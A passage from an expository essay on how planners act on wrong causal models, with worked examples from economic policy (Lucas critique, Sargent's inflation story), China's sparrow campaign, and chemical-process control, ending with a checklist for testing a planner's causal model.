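permanent credit                     0.90 × 1.14  −  0.85 × 0.90  =  0.261
credit this year only                0.90 × 1.14  −  0.85 × 1.00  =  0.176
no credit, 1 in 5 chance next year   1.00 × 1.14  −  0.85 × 0.98  =  0.307
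```

A permanent credit lowers the yearly cost by 0.029. A temporary one lowers it much more, because a firm buys at a discount and still owns something worth the full price when the discount ends. If the credit lasts one year and comes back after five years on average, switching it on lowers the cost from 0.307 to 0.176. That is 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit, and the ratio would be about 7 if the credit came and went every other year. These ratios depend on Lucas's assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce them. The old estimate had the right sign in this case, but the government would have underestimated the effect of its own policy.

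Lucas also showed why the slope of the Phillips curve can depend on policy. Suppose each supplier sees the price of its own product but not prices in general. When its price rises unexpectedly, it has to guess how much of the rise reflects demand for its product, which is a reason to produce more, and how much is general inflation, which is not. The best guess attributes to its own market the share

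```
variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)
```

Let the variance of relative prices be 1. If the general price level is steady, with a variance of 0.25, suppliers treat 80% of a price surprise as real demand, and output responds strongly. If the government tries to exploit this with erratic bursts of inflation and the variance of the general price level rises to 4, the share falls to 20%. Lucas added that a sustained rise in average inflation would have no effect on output in this economy, even though a plot of inflation against output would appear to show a stable trade-off. Adding past inflation rates to the regression wouldn't reveal the problem.

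### A wrong model that fits all its data

The planner in the table sees its curve shift from year to year until inflation settles at 5. After that, the wrong model fits everything the planner observes. Thomas Sargent used this situation in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) to explain why the United States had high inflation in the 1970s. He called it a self-confirming equilibrium, a game theory term for a state in which people's beliefs are correct about everything that happens under their current behaviour but may be wrong about what would happen if they behaved differently.

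Suppose the planner aims for inflation of 5, everyone expects 5, and small shocks push actual inflation a little above or below it. Putting expected inflation of 5 into the true relation gives

```
unemployment  =  5 − (inflation − 5)  =  10 − inflation
```

The planner fits a line to these data and gets exactly unemployment = 10 − inflation. It minimises (10 − inflation)² + inflation² and gets an inflation rate of 5, so it keeps aiming for 5 and produces more data of the same kind. Held-out data confirm the line, and a longer record only makes the estimate more precise. The line predicts that zero inflation would mean unemployment of 10, and therefore a loss of 100. If the planner aimed for zero inflation and people came to expect it, unemployment would be 5 and the loss 25.

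The slope of −1 correctly describes the effect of a surprise, but it is a mistake to use it for a change that people will see coming. The data can't correct this mistake because expected inflation was 5 in every year they cover.

In *Escaping Nash Inflation* (2002), In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Thomas Sargent studied how a planner might leave this state. Their planner keeps re-estimating its curve and gives more weight to recent data. Occasionally, a run of chance shocks makes the curve look flatter than it is. If the estimated slope falls from −1 to −0.5, for example, the planner's line for unemployment becomes 7.5 − 0.5 × inflation, and its best inflation target falls from 5 to 3. People then expect 3, and unemployment stays at 5. The recent data now include points with different inflation and the same unemployment, so the next estimate is flatter still, and inflation soon falls close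 to zero. The evidence from this accidental experiment fades as the data age, and during the years of steady low inflation that follow, inflation again varies only through surprises. The estimated slope therefore returns to −1, and inflation slowly climbs towards 5.

The model reproduces a sharp fall in inflation like the one in the United States after 1979, but this doesn't show that officials learned this way. Economists had been arguing about the role of expectations since the late 1960s, and the Federal Reserve might have changed course because it accepted their argument or because the public had lost patience with inflation.

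### The dieter's dilemma

Ran Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016) studies a planner who draws the wrong causal diagram, estimates every link in it correctly and acts on the result. The planner's actions affect the data and therefore the estimates. The main example is a person deciding whether to diet who watches the level of a chemical in his blood.

```
truth                diet  →  chemical  ←  health
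dieter's diagram     diet  →  chemical  →  health
```

Both dieting and good health keep the chemical normal, but the chemical has no effect on health. The dieter has reversed that arrow. Suppose he is healthy half of the time whatever he eats, and the chemical is abnormal only when he is unhealthy and not dieting. To estimate the benefit of a diet, he follows the arrows in his diagram:

```
estimated P(healthy | diet)  =  Σ  P(chemical | diet) × P(healthy | chemical)
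```

Each factor on the right is correct and comes from his own records. If he has never dieted, the chemical has been normal exactly when he was healthy, so he concludes that a normal level guarantees health. Dieting always makes the level normal, so he expects dieting to raise his chance of being healthy from 0.5 to 1.

Once he starts dieting, the chemical is sometimes normal on days when he is unhealthy, and it becomes weaker evidence of health.

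| Share of days on the diet | P(healthy) when the chemical is normal | Estimated gain from dieting | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Nearly 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The estimated gain shrinks as he diets more, but it never reaches zero. Suppose being healthy adds 1 to his utility and a day of dieting subtracts 0.3. The estimated gain exceeds 0.3 when he rarely diets, so he diets more, and falls below 0.3 when he diets nearly every day, so he diets less. He settles at dieting two days in three, where the estimated gain equals 0.3, even though the diet does nothing for his health. As with Sargent's planner, his belief and his behaviour each depend on the other.

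Sargent's planner has no data from another average rate of inflation, but the dieter has records of many days with and without the diet. Comparing them directly would show that he was equally healthy on both. His diagram also implies that diet and health are unrelated among days with the same chemical level, which he could check and find false. On days when the chemical was normal, he was always healthy if he wasn't dieting, but only half the time if he was. He overlooks this because he estimates only the links in his diagram.

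### How much did estimated relations shift?

If the Lucas critique matters in practice, equations estimated before a large change in policy should fail after it. A change in the US central bank's policy seems to provide a test. Economists often summarise the bank's behaviour with a Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and the gap between actual and potential output. John Taylor estimated that the bank raised its rate by 0.81 percentage points for each extra point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. Yet simple equations that predict output and inflation from their past values, with no role for expectations, often pass statistical tests for stability across the same decades.

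Rudebusch used simulations to check whether such tests would detect the effect in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (a 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2005). He built artificial economies in which the critique was true by construction, because people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule. Each simulated record had 120 quarters under a rule estimated from the earlier decades, then 120 quarters under a rule from the later ones. He fitted the simple backward-looking equations to each half and applied a Chow test, which checks whether the coefficients differ between the halves. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of three pairs of rules and three economies, in which expectations had a modest, strong or extreme influence.

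The test is meant to report a break 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Every simulation included a change, yet the median rate of reported breaks was 6%. The highest rates were 15.8% for the output equation and 13.4% for the inflation equation. Even with 60 years of data and the exact date of the change, an economist would therefore usually have concluded that the equations were stable.

A weak test could produce this result even if the coefficients had moved a lot, so Rudebusch also measured how far they moved. One measure was the sum of the weights on past inflation in the inflation equation, which policymakers in Sargent's story use to judge whether inflation can lower unemployment permanently. Across six policy rules, the average sum varied by 0.04 in the modestly forward-looking economy, 0.18 in the strongly forward-looking one and 0.13 in the extreme one. Rudebusch considered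 these shifts small. The main exception came when he made spending more sensitive to interest rates, so that a change of rule had more effect.

Rudebusch's simulations leave out a case that may be important, in which the central bank raises its rate by less than one point for each point of inflation. Such a weak rule makes the model economy unstable, so Rudebusch raised the earlier responses to 1.1 and increased the later ones in proportion. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) studies the weak rule, using a model in which several different outcomes can be consistent with what people expect if the response is too weak. A change of rule then alters the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients. Once the tests allow for the change in the errors, the study finds that the critique does matter in practice. Both results can be right, since only the 2009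 model includes the kind of policy that some economists blame for the inflation of the 1970s.

Christopher Sims raised a more basic doubt in 1982. As Rudebusch reports it, Sims considered it unrealistic to study a sudden and permanent change of rule that nobody had thought possible. People know that governments change their minds, so they assign probabilities to a range of possible policies. A seemingly new rule may be one more draw from that range, and an equation estimated over many such draws already reflects how people respond to them. On this view, an estimated relation can be a reasonable guide to a policy similar to ones people have seen before, but not to one far outside their experience.

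According to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon showed that Lucas's critique also applies to the strategy he and Sargent recommended. Suppose an economist estimates how people behave under a rule they believe is permanent, and then advises the government to replace it. The economist is assuming that people did not foresee that the government might take such advice.

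### Judging a new rule from old surprises

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf gave a more constructive reply in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023). They asked when evidence gathered under an old rule is enough to predict the effects of a new one, without a full model of how people make decisions. They use the estimated effects of policy shocks, which are policy changes that were not a response to the state of the economy.

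Their condition is that a rule matters to people only through the path of policy they expect from it. Households deciding whether to borrow care about this year's and next year's interest rates, and the formula that produced those rates makes no difference. If so, an economist can reproduce a new rule's effects by combining shocks that lead people to expect the same path. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that an oil shock raises inflation, and that the economist has estimated these effects under the old rule:

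```
effect on inflation                           this year    next year

oil shock under the old rule                     +2           +1
surprise rate rise this year                     −1            0
rate rise next year, announced this year         −0.5         −1
```

The new rule keeps inflation at zero after an oil shock. One unit of the announced rise removes next year's inflation and half a point of this year's, and 1.5 units of the surprise rise remove this year's remaining 1.5 points. People learn the whole path when the oil shock arrives, as they would under the new rule, so they form the same expectations.

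Someone who had estimated only the effect of a surprise rise might try to reach the same result with two surprises, 2 units this year and 1 unit next year. By this calculation, inflation would be zero in both years. But people who live under a known rule would expect next year's rise, and their response would lower this year's inflation by a further 0.5. The calculation fails for the reason Lucas gave, which is that it treats an expected rise as a surprise.

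The exact result requires knowing the effects of announcements about every future date, but economists have reliable estimates for only a few kinds of shock. McKay and Wolf therefore look for the combination of available shocks that comes closest to the new rule, and the remaining gap shows how good the approximation is. Their result also assumes that effects are linear, so it is less suited to very large changes. It doesn't cover Lucas's suppliers, who use the government's rule to work out how much of a price rise is general inflation. The rule affects how they interpret prices as well as what they expect the government to do.

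### British monetary targets

Goodhart's law came out of such a case. In the 1960s, British economists estimated how much money people hold at different incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, so the Bank of England, where Goodhart worked as an adviser, seemed able to slow the growth of money by raising interest rates. In September 1971 the authorities abolished their ceilings on bank lending and prepared to rely on interest rates instead. Broad money, which includes most bank deposits, then grew by roughly a quarter in each of 1972 and 1973, far more than the old equations could explain.

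Part of the explanation is that the equations left out the effect of market rates on the interest banks paid on deposits. When banks paid little interest, a rise in market rates led people to hold less money. After 1971 banks competed for large deposits, so they offered more interest when market rates rose, and holding money stayed attractive. At times companies could even profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan at another, which raised total deposits without financing any spending.

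In December 1973 the Bank of England introduced a scheme, nicknamed the corset, that penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging loans between companies and other lenders, which kept the loans off the banks' own books. The measured deposits grew more slowly, but much of the lending continued elsewhere. When the authorities ended the corset in June 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks, and broad money rose by about 5% in one month. The government had just set a target of 7% to 11% for broad money growth over the year or so to spring 1981, but actual growth was above 18%.

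Broad money overshot its target, but inflation, which the target was supposed to control, still fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983, while unemployment rose steeply. Broad money growth was also a poor guide under the corset, when it slowed without a matching fall in lending.

This case is only partly causal Goodhart. The missing path through deposit rates is a causal error, and holding down a measured total while credit flows through other channels resembles causal Goodhart too, because it changes the measure without restraining credit itself. But abolishing the lending ceilings would have disturbed the old relation even if nobody had wanted to control money, so that disturbance came from a change in conditions rather than from targeting. The banks' evasion of the corset also fits Garrabrant's adversarial type, because they moved the measured quantity for their own purposes. These causes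 can't be cleanly separated from the record, since the reforms, the competition for deposits and the attempts at control overlapped.

### China's sparrow campaign

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to exterminate flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. The first three spread disease, but the government targeted sparrows because they ate grain, although they also eat insects that damage crops. Millions of people destroyed nests, shot birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep sparrows from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. Within two years people had killed about two billion sparrows. A famine that began in 1959 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people by 1961. Manheim's example of the regulator who removes crop-eating birds alludes to this campaign.

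```
sparrows  →  grain eaten                    →  smaller harvest
sparrows  →  fewer insects  →  less damage  →  larger harvest
```

The government acted on the upper path alone. In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the lower path made a difference. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they used modern sightings and data on climate and soil to score how well each county suited the birds. Killing the sparrows should have mattered more where there had been many, so the researchers compared harvests and deaths in counties with high and low scores, before and after 1958. The harvest figures came from county histories published in the 1990s, when officials had less reason to exaggerate. The data covered 421 rice-growing counties and 495 wheat-growing counties.

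Before 1958, harvests in suitable counties had not been falling behind those elsewhere. From 1958 to 1961, a county with a suitability score one standard deviation higher lost an additional 5.3% of its rice output and 8.7% of its wheat output. Harvests recovered after the government took sparrows off the list in 1960. Adding up these effects nationwide, Frank and colleagues attribute about 27 million tonnes of lost grain to the campaign, or roughly a fifth of the output lost during the famine.

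The estimates for deaths are less certain. In 1960, the worst year, a county with a score one standard deviation higher had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, or 9.6% of that year's average death rate. Over 1958 to 1961, the estimated effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A simpler comparison between counties above and below the median score gives 5.1 extra deaths per 1,000 a year, with a standard error of about 2.2. Frank and colleagues estimate nearly two million deaths in total, or about 6.5% of the deaths they count during the famine.

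Much of that toll also depended on the state's demands for grain. The state took a share of each county's grain, and in the suitable counties it raised its demands while harvests were falling. Frank and colleagues think it probably did so because it expected larger harvests once the sparrows had gone. In 1960 a vice premier was still claiming that yields were growing steadily. If this explanation is right, the same wrong model led officials first to kill the sparrows, which reduced the harvest, and then to take more of it, while inflated reports from local governments hid the mistake. Frank and colleagues doubt that killing the sparrows would have caused all these deaths without the demands for grain.

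The evidence is weakest on the insects, because no systematic records of pest outbreaks exist. Reports from 1959 describe swarms in the countryside and city trees stripped of their leaves. Harvests of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from locusts, rose in the suitable counties after 1960. That fits the explanation, but the government had also just begun to let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves. Other policies of the time, such as collective farming and the drive to make steel, could have harmed the same counties. Controlling for measures of these policies didn't remove the effect, though some estimates became less precise.

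The data therefore support Manheim's example on harvests, and indicate that the campaign was one of several contributors to the famine. The example fits his definition of causal Goodhart less well, because he reserves the term for actions that change the causal structure. Sparrows had eaten insects before the campaign, and the planners had left that path out of their model. This is the same error as irrigating from the salty well, and it falls under the wider definition used here. The scale of the campaign added to the problem, since the planners couldn't learn what would happen with almost no sparrows from records of years with normal numbers.

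Some people had anticipated these indirect effects, although an article on the website VoxDev attributes the catastrophe to a failure to do so. Before the campaign began, the biologist Zhu Xi objected that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to bring the birds back from abroad. Zhu asked for more research first. The government could have used existing knowledge to add the missing arrow to its causal model, but it went ahead without it.

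## Worked cases from engineering control

Operators and automatic controllers in a chemical plant react to what they measure, so the plant's records mix the effects of their actions with the reasons for them. This happens even though the plant itself can't anticipate its owner's plans. The resulting errors are easier to calculate than those in economic policy because an engineer can usually write down the controller's rule exactly and test the plant.

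### Froth, pressure and yield

The statistician George Box gave an early example in *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966). In a chemical process, operators raise the pressure whenever the mixture froths. An unmeasured impurity causes the froth and also lowers the yield, while pressure has no direct effect on the yield.

```
impurity  →  froth  →  pressure
impurity  →  yield
```

Suppose one batch in five contains the impurity. Clean batches yield 80% and impure ones 70%, and the operators raise the pressure in every impure batch and no others. The records then show yields of 80% at normal pressure and 70% at high pressure. A planner that treats this difference as the effect of pressure will forbid high pressure and predict that the average yield will rise from 78% to 80%. The yield stays at 78%, and a fifth of the batches now froth unchecked.

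A regression on these records would give pressure what Box calls a "highly significant coefficient". The coefficient is good enough to predict the yield from passive observation, but Box writes that to learn the effect of interfering with a system, "you have to interfere with it (not just passively observe it)".

Thirty years later, Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, repeated the warning about happenstance data, meaning data that don't come from a planned experiment. He added that regression on such data can go badly wrong when errors in successive readings are related. For example, if nine-tenths of each deviation carries over to the next reading, 1,000 readings estimate an average about as precisely as 53 independent ones. Plants often log a reading every minute, so a confounded coefficient can also look far more certain than it is.

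### When a controller chose the inputs

The operators in Box's example followed a rule that linked their action to the state of the plant. An automatic controller follows such a rule continuously. Let y be the plant's output, such as a temperature, measured as a deviation from its target. Let u be the input, such as the opening of a steam valve, and let v be everything else that affects the output.

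```
plant        y  =  g·u + v
controller   u  =  −k·y
```

The gain g is the effect of the valve on the temperature, which the planner needs to know. The number k sets how strongly the controller reacts. With g = 2 and k = 0.5, substituting the controller's rule into the plant's equation gives

```
y  =  2 × (−0.5·y) + v     so     y  =  v/2     and     u  =  −v/4
```

The controller works well, since it halves every disturbance. But in the records y is always exactly −2 times u, so a regression of y on u gives a slope of −2 and a perfect fit. Opening the valve appears to cool the plant, although it heats it. The regression has recovered the controller's rule, rearranged as y = −u/k, instead of the plant's behaviour, so the slope would be −2 whether the true gain g were 2, 20 or 0.

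An engineer can recognise the error because the fitted slope depends on k. If someone retunes the controller from k = 0.5 to k = 1, the slope changes from −2 to −1, although the plant is unchanged. The retuning also provides some evidence about the gain. The output equals v/(1 + gk), so if the gain is 2, the output's standard deviation falls from a half to a third of the disturbance's. If the disturbances are equally strong before and after the retuning, the output's standard deviation should therefore fall by a factor of 1.5.

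### Adding a test signal

A more dependable method is to add a small random signal r to the controller's output while the controller keeps running. The input becomes u = −k·y + r, and the same substitution gives

```
y  =  r + v/2
u  =  r/2 − v/4

slope of y on u  =  (Var(r)/2 − Var(v)/8) / (Var(r)/4 + Var(v)/16)
```

The slope is now a compromise between the controller's rule and the plant's gain. The share of each depends on how large the test signal is compared with the disturbances. With Var(v) = 1, the results are

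| Var(r) | Slope of y on u | R² | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.86 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 10.25 |

A stronger signal brings the slope closer to the true gain of 2 but disturbs production more. A signal strong enough to give a slope of 1.90 raises the output's variance to 41 times its level under the controller alone. The least accurate estimate of the gain in the table has the best fit.

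The engineer can do much better with a weak signal by using it as an instrument, a variable that affects the output only through the input and is unrelated to the disturbances. One unit of r raises u by half a unit and y by one unit on average. Dividing the second effect by the first gives

```
Cov(y, r) / Cov(u, r)  =  Var(r) / (Var(r)/2)  =  2
```

This holds for any size of signal. A weak signal makes the estimate noisier, but more data reduces the noise. With Var(r) = 1, the standard error is about 0.2 after 100 independent readings. With Var(r) = 0.1, the same precision takes 1,000 readings. More data does not correct the error in the regression slope of −0.86.

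Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, because they must identify the plant's behaviour while feedback connects its output to its input. Course slides from Linköping University divide the methods into direct, indirect and joint input-output approaches. A direct method fits a model to u and y without using knowledge of the controller. An indirect method, as Pelckmans (2010) explains, estimates the effect of the external signal on the output, then uses the known controller to calculate the plant's gain. Here the signal's effect is 1, so the engineer solves g/(1 + 0.5g) = 1 and gets 2. This method requires the controller to behave as its settings suggest. If it reacts with k = 0.5 but the engineer believes k is 0.4, the same calculation gives 1.67. A joint method treats both u and y as responses to r, as in the instrument approach, and doesn't need k.

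Direct methods can work when the controller acts on the previous reading, as many do, so that today's input depends on yesterday's output. If each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, yesterday's output contains no information about today's disturbance, and ordinary regression gives the right gain. But real disturbances, such as a cold spell or a bad delivery of raw material, often persist. Suppose g = 2, k = 0.25 and the controller acts one step late.

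| Share of the disturbance that carries over to the next step | Slope of y on u |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −2 |

*An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) traces the direct method's bias to this correlation between the input and the noise in the output. It also shows how to avoid the bias by including a suitable description of the noise in the model, including how disturbances carry over. In an example from the Linköping slides, a model with the correct structure recovers the plant accurately from closed-loop data. The method therefore needs an accurate model of the noise as well as the plant. The records must also contain some movement that the controller's rule doesn't fully explain, so no noise model can help in the example where y always equals −2u.

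Switching the controller off for the experiment would remove the correlation, but it may be unsafe, and it isn't always the best choice even when it is safe. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) found that when noise is the only source of error and the amount of data is fixed, closed-loop data give a better controller than open-loop data. Closed-loop data record how the plant behaves under conditions close to those in which the new controller will run.

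### A distillation column that magnifies small errors

Even when a planner knows every gain correctly, small errors in carrying out the plan can produce a very bad result, as happens in the next case.

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour rich in the lighter component rises, and liquid rich in the heavier component runs down. The operator can change the reflux, the condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup, the vapour produced at the bottom. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, modelled a column that should deliver a top product containing 99% light component and a bottom product containing 1%. Once the column settles, the light component in each product changes as follows:

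```
top product      =  0.878 × reflux  −  0.864 × boilup
bottom product   =  1.082 × reflux  −  1.096 × boilup
```

Suppose a planner must raise the first output by one unit while holding the second constant. By solving the two equations, it calculates that it should raise the reflux by 39.9 and the boilup by 39.4. Now suppose the valves are inaccurate, so the reflux changes by 20% more than intended and the boilup by 20% less.

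| | Planned change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| Boilup | 39.4 | 31.5 |
| Reflux minus boilup | 0.5 | 16.4 |
| Top product | 1 | 14.8 |
| Bottom product | 0 | 17.3 |

The third row explains the result. Raising reflux and boilup together circulates more liquid and vapour inside the column, which makes both products slightly purer. Raising reflux without boilup sends more material out at the bottom and less at the top. Half of the feed is light component, so the column must take off about half the feed at the top. If it takes off less, the rest of the light component leaves at the bottom. A small imbalance therefore spoils the products, while even a large increase in circulation improves them only a little.

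To produce the weak effect, the planner had to command two large changes whose strong effects nearly cancel. Errors of 20% in opposite directions stop them from cancelling. If both valves had delivered 20% too much, the top product would have moved by 1.2 instead of 1, and the bottom product would not have moved.

An engineer can measure this sensitivity by finding the combinations of inputs with the largest and smallest gains. In this column, those gains are 1.972 and 0.0139. Their ratio, the condition number, is about 142, and engineers call a plant with a high condition number ill-conditioned. A plan that uses the combination with the largest gain is much safer. Suppose the planner wants to raise the top product by 0.625 and the bottom product by 0.781, which requires 0.36 more reflux and 0.36 less boilup. With the same valve errors, the products move by 0.626 and 0.780.

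Unlike the failure in the controller's records, this one involves no hidden factor that affects both the inputs and the outputs. The planner already has the gains right, so more records from the column would only confirm them. If the valve errors were constant, a few test changes would reveal them and the planner could correct for them. But Skogestad and colleagues stress that the actual inputs are always somewhat uncertain, and flow measurements, which can reduce this uncertainty, have errors of their own.

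Feedback helps, but not enough in this design. In the simulation, a controller based on the inverted model kept correcting the inputs as the products changed, but both outputs still reached about 6 before settling at the intended 1 and 0. A simpler controller, which paired each product with one input, was barely affected by the valve errors, but it was slow. Its time constant for correcting disturbances was about 0.2 minutes in the strong direction and about 30 minutes in the weak direction.

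The best remedy in the paper was to have the planner set the distillate, the amount of product taken off at the top, directly and let the reflux follow. The same one-unit plan then needs 0.51 less distillate and 39.4 more boilup. If the distillate change is 20% too large and the boilup change 20% too small, the top product moves by 0.98 and the bottom product by 0.22. The condition number is still about 71, but an error in boilup can no longer upset the balance between the two products. To judge whether a plan is fragile, an engineer therefore has to know where the errors enter as well as the condition number.

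All of these figures come from a linear model that Skogestad and colleagues admit is very crude. In a more realistic study, *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (1988), Skogestad and Morari also rejected control that relies on inverting the column's steady-state gains when the inputs are uncertain. Later designs included the uncertainty from the start. In *Two-degree-of-freedom controller design for an ill-conditioned distillation process using µ-synthesis* (1999), Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle searched for a controller that would perform acceptably under the worst error in a stated range. Their controller met every objective of a distillation benchmark set for a 1991 conference.

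### A reactor model with a missing reaction

In real-time optimisation, a program updates a model of the plant from the latest measurements, calculates the most profitable settings, applies them and repeats. The updates correct only the errors that the model's adjustable parameters can represent, so they don't fully protect the program from a wrong model.

Box (1957) had described a related difficulty in moving a process from the laboratory to a full-sized plant. The change of scale can distort and shift the relation between settings and yield, so the best laboratory settings give disappointing results. More laboratory work only finds the laboratory's optimum again, so engineers have to look for the plant's optimum on the plant itself. Box proposed evolutionary operation, in which they make small planned changes during normal production and move towards whatever works better.

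Williams and Otto published a standard test problem for computer control in 1960. Their reactor turns two raw materials, A and B, into a valuable product P, a less valuable by-product E and a waste G. The reactions go through an intermediate substance, C, which researchers who study real-time optimisation usually leave out of the model they give the planner.

```
plant                    planner's model

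A + B  →  C              A + 2B     →  P + E
B + C  →  P + E          A + B + P  →  G
C + P  →  G
```

In the usual version, the planner sets the reactor's temperature and the feed of B, while the feed of A stays at 1.8275 kg per second. Profit is the value of P and E minus the cost of the raw materials. At the benchmark's prices, the plant's profit peaks at about $191 per second, with a feed of 4.787 kg of B per second and a temperature of 89.7 °C.

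Suppose the planner measures how much P and E the plant makes and adjusts the model's two rate constants until the model reproduces both amounts exactly. It keeps the temperature dependence of each rate from the benchmark's standard model. After each refit, the planner moves the plant to the model's new optimum.

If the plant starts at its true optimum, the refitted model predicts the current profit perfectly. But it also predicts that each degree of cooling would raise profit by about $3 per second, when cooling would actually gain nothing. The planner therefore leaves the optimum. Solving the equations for the plant and the model shows where it stops.

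| | Feed of B (kg/s) | Temperature (°C) | Actual profit ($/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant's optimum | 4.79 | 89.7 | 191 |
| Where refitting stops | 4.75 | 84.7 | 184 |

At the second point, the refitted model again matches the measured amounts of P and E, and its calculated optimum is where the plant is already running, so the planner keeps the current settings. This loses about 3.5% of the available profit, and further measurements at the same settings don't reveal the loss.

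Two adjustable parameters are enough to match two measured amounts, but the optimum depends on four slopes, which describe how each amount changes with temperature and with feed. The planner has no parameters left to correct those slopes. Similarly, in Sargent's account of inflation, the policymaker's wrong curve fitted all the data that the policy produced. The reactor model has an ordinary error in its form, which stays hidden because the data come from one operating point, whereas in Sargent's case people also react to the policymaker's decisions.

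The size of the loss depends on what the planner measures and which parameters it adjusts. A model with the wrong reactions can still lead to the right settings if its slopes happen to be zero at the plant's optimum after refitting.

### Correcting the slopes

Modifier adaptation changes what the planner learns from the plant. Alejandro Marchetti, Benoît Chachuat and Dominique Bonvin gave the method its usual form in 2009, building on work from the late 1970s. The planner keeps its imperfect model and adds a correction to the predicted profit. If s stands for the settings, the correction is

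```
corrected profit(s)  =  model profit(s)  +  λ × (s − current s)

λ  =  measured slope of the plant's profit  −  slope of the model's profit
```

There is one λ for each setting. The corrected model has the same slopes as the plant at the current settings. If the planner settles there, the corrected model's slopes must be zero, so the plant's slopes are zero too. Refitting doesn't guarantee this, because it corrects the predicted profit but not its slopes.

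Where refitting stopped, both of the model's slopes are zero. The plant's actual profit rises by about $2.90 per second for each extra degree and falls by about $15.60 for each extra kilogram of B per second. Those two slopes become the corrections.

```
corrected profit  =  model profit  +  2.90 × (temperature − 84.7)  −  15.60 × (feed of B − 4.75)
```

The optimum of this corrected model is close to 87.7 °C and 4.5 kg of B per second, where the plant earns about $190 per second. One correction recovers most of the loss. If the planner measures the slopes again and repeats the procedure, it approaches the true optimum, even though the model still leaves out the intermediate substance and includes only two reactions.

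A curve is flat at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak, so matching a zero slope isn't enough. The corrected model must have a peak at the plant's optimum, which requires the original model to have roughly the right curvature there. Planners often move only part of the way to each new optimum, because a full step can overshoot. If the plant has safety or quality limits, they correct the predictions for those limits in the same way.

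The hard part is measuring the plant's slopes. The simplest method changes one setting at a time, waits for the plant to settle and compares the profits. Suppose each profit measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of $0.50 per second. At the point where refitting stopped, the true slope for temperature is 2.9, and raising the temperature by one degree would estimate it with a random error of about 0.7. Raising it by four degrees would reduce the random error to about 0.2, but the profit curve bends over that distance, so the measured slope would be only about 1.7. With many settings, the tests also take so long that the plant may change before they are finished.

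Much of the recent work tries to get the same information from fewer tests. Antonio del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2021) fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve with uncertainty estimates, to the difference between the plant and the model. The planner can then use all its past measurements to estimate the correction. It also restricts each move to a region where the corrected model can be expected to be accurate. Such methods still need varied operating data, because a slope can't be estimated from measurements at a single point.

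### What to check first

The four cases call for different first checks, and an engineer can do most of them before changing anything on the plant.

| Case | First check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and yield | Ask who changed the pressure and why | They were responding to froth, or to anything else linked to the yield |
| Records from a controlled plant | Find the controller's rule and compare −1/k with the fitted slope | The two are close, or the slope changed when someone retuned the controller |
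| Distillation column | Recalculate the plan with input errors in opposite directions | The products change by far more than the inputs did |
| Reactor | Make a small change from the settled point and compare the change in profit with the prediction | The difference is larger than the measurement error can explain |

For the reactor, the engineer should change the temperature and the feed of B separately, because a combined change can hide the model's error. The model correctly predicts that a rise of 1 °C together with an extra 0.19 kg of B per second would leave the profit almost unchanged, even though both of its slopes are wrong. The engineer should also wait for the plant to settle after each change, because a reading taken too early may show only part of the effect.

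## How to test a planner's causal model before acting on it

A builder can test a planner's causal model in five steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. List the actions the plan relies on and the effect the model predicts for each.
2. Find out what drove those actions in the data.
3. Test the model on records from a policy it wasn't trained on.
4. Compare the model's ranking of several plans with their real ranking.
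5. Run a small randomised trial of the chosen plan against the current one, and compare the predicted gain with the real gain.

The first two steps need only the plan, the records and someone who knows how people chose the recorded actions. The third needs records from a second policy, and the last two need real-world tests or a trusted simulator.

### What the plan relies on

Suppose a planner proposes three changes on the second farm, where the farmer watered more in hot weeks. To see how much each change contributes to the predicted gain, the builder reverts them to current practice one at a time and reruns the model.

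| Action in the plan | Predicted gain | What drove the action in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Water half a unit less each week | 0.86 | The farmer's sense of the heat |
| Fertilise twice as often | 0.30 | A fixed timetable |
| Drain the lower field | 1.00 | Nobody had drained a field; the model inferred the effect from fields on a slope |

The gains add up to 2.16 if the actions don't affect each other. Only 0.30 of this, about 14%, is based on records in which the timing of the action was unrelated to the crops.

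The first column comes from the plan and the second from the model, so the list can't include a side effect that the model leaves out. To find such side effects, the builder has to ask people who know the system, as the Chinese government could have asked the biologist Zhu Xi about sparrows.

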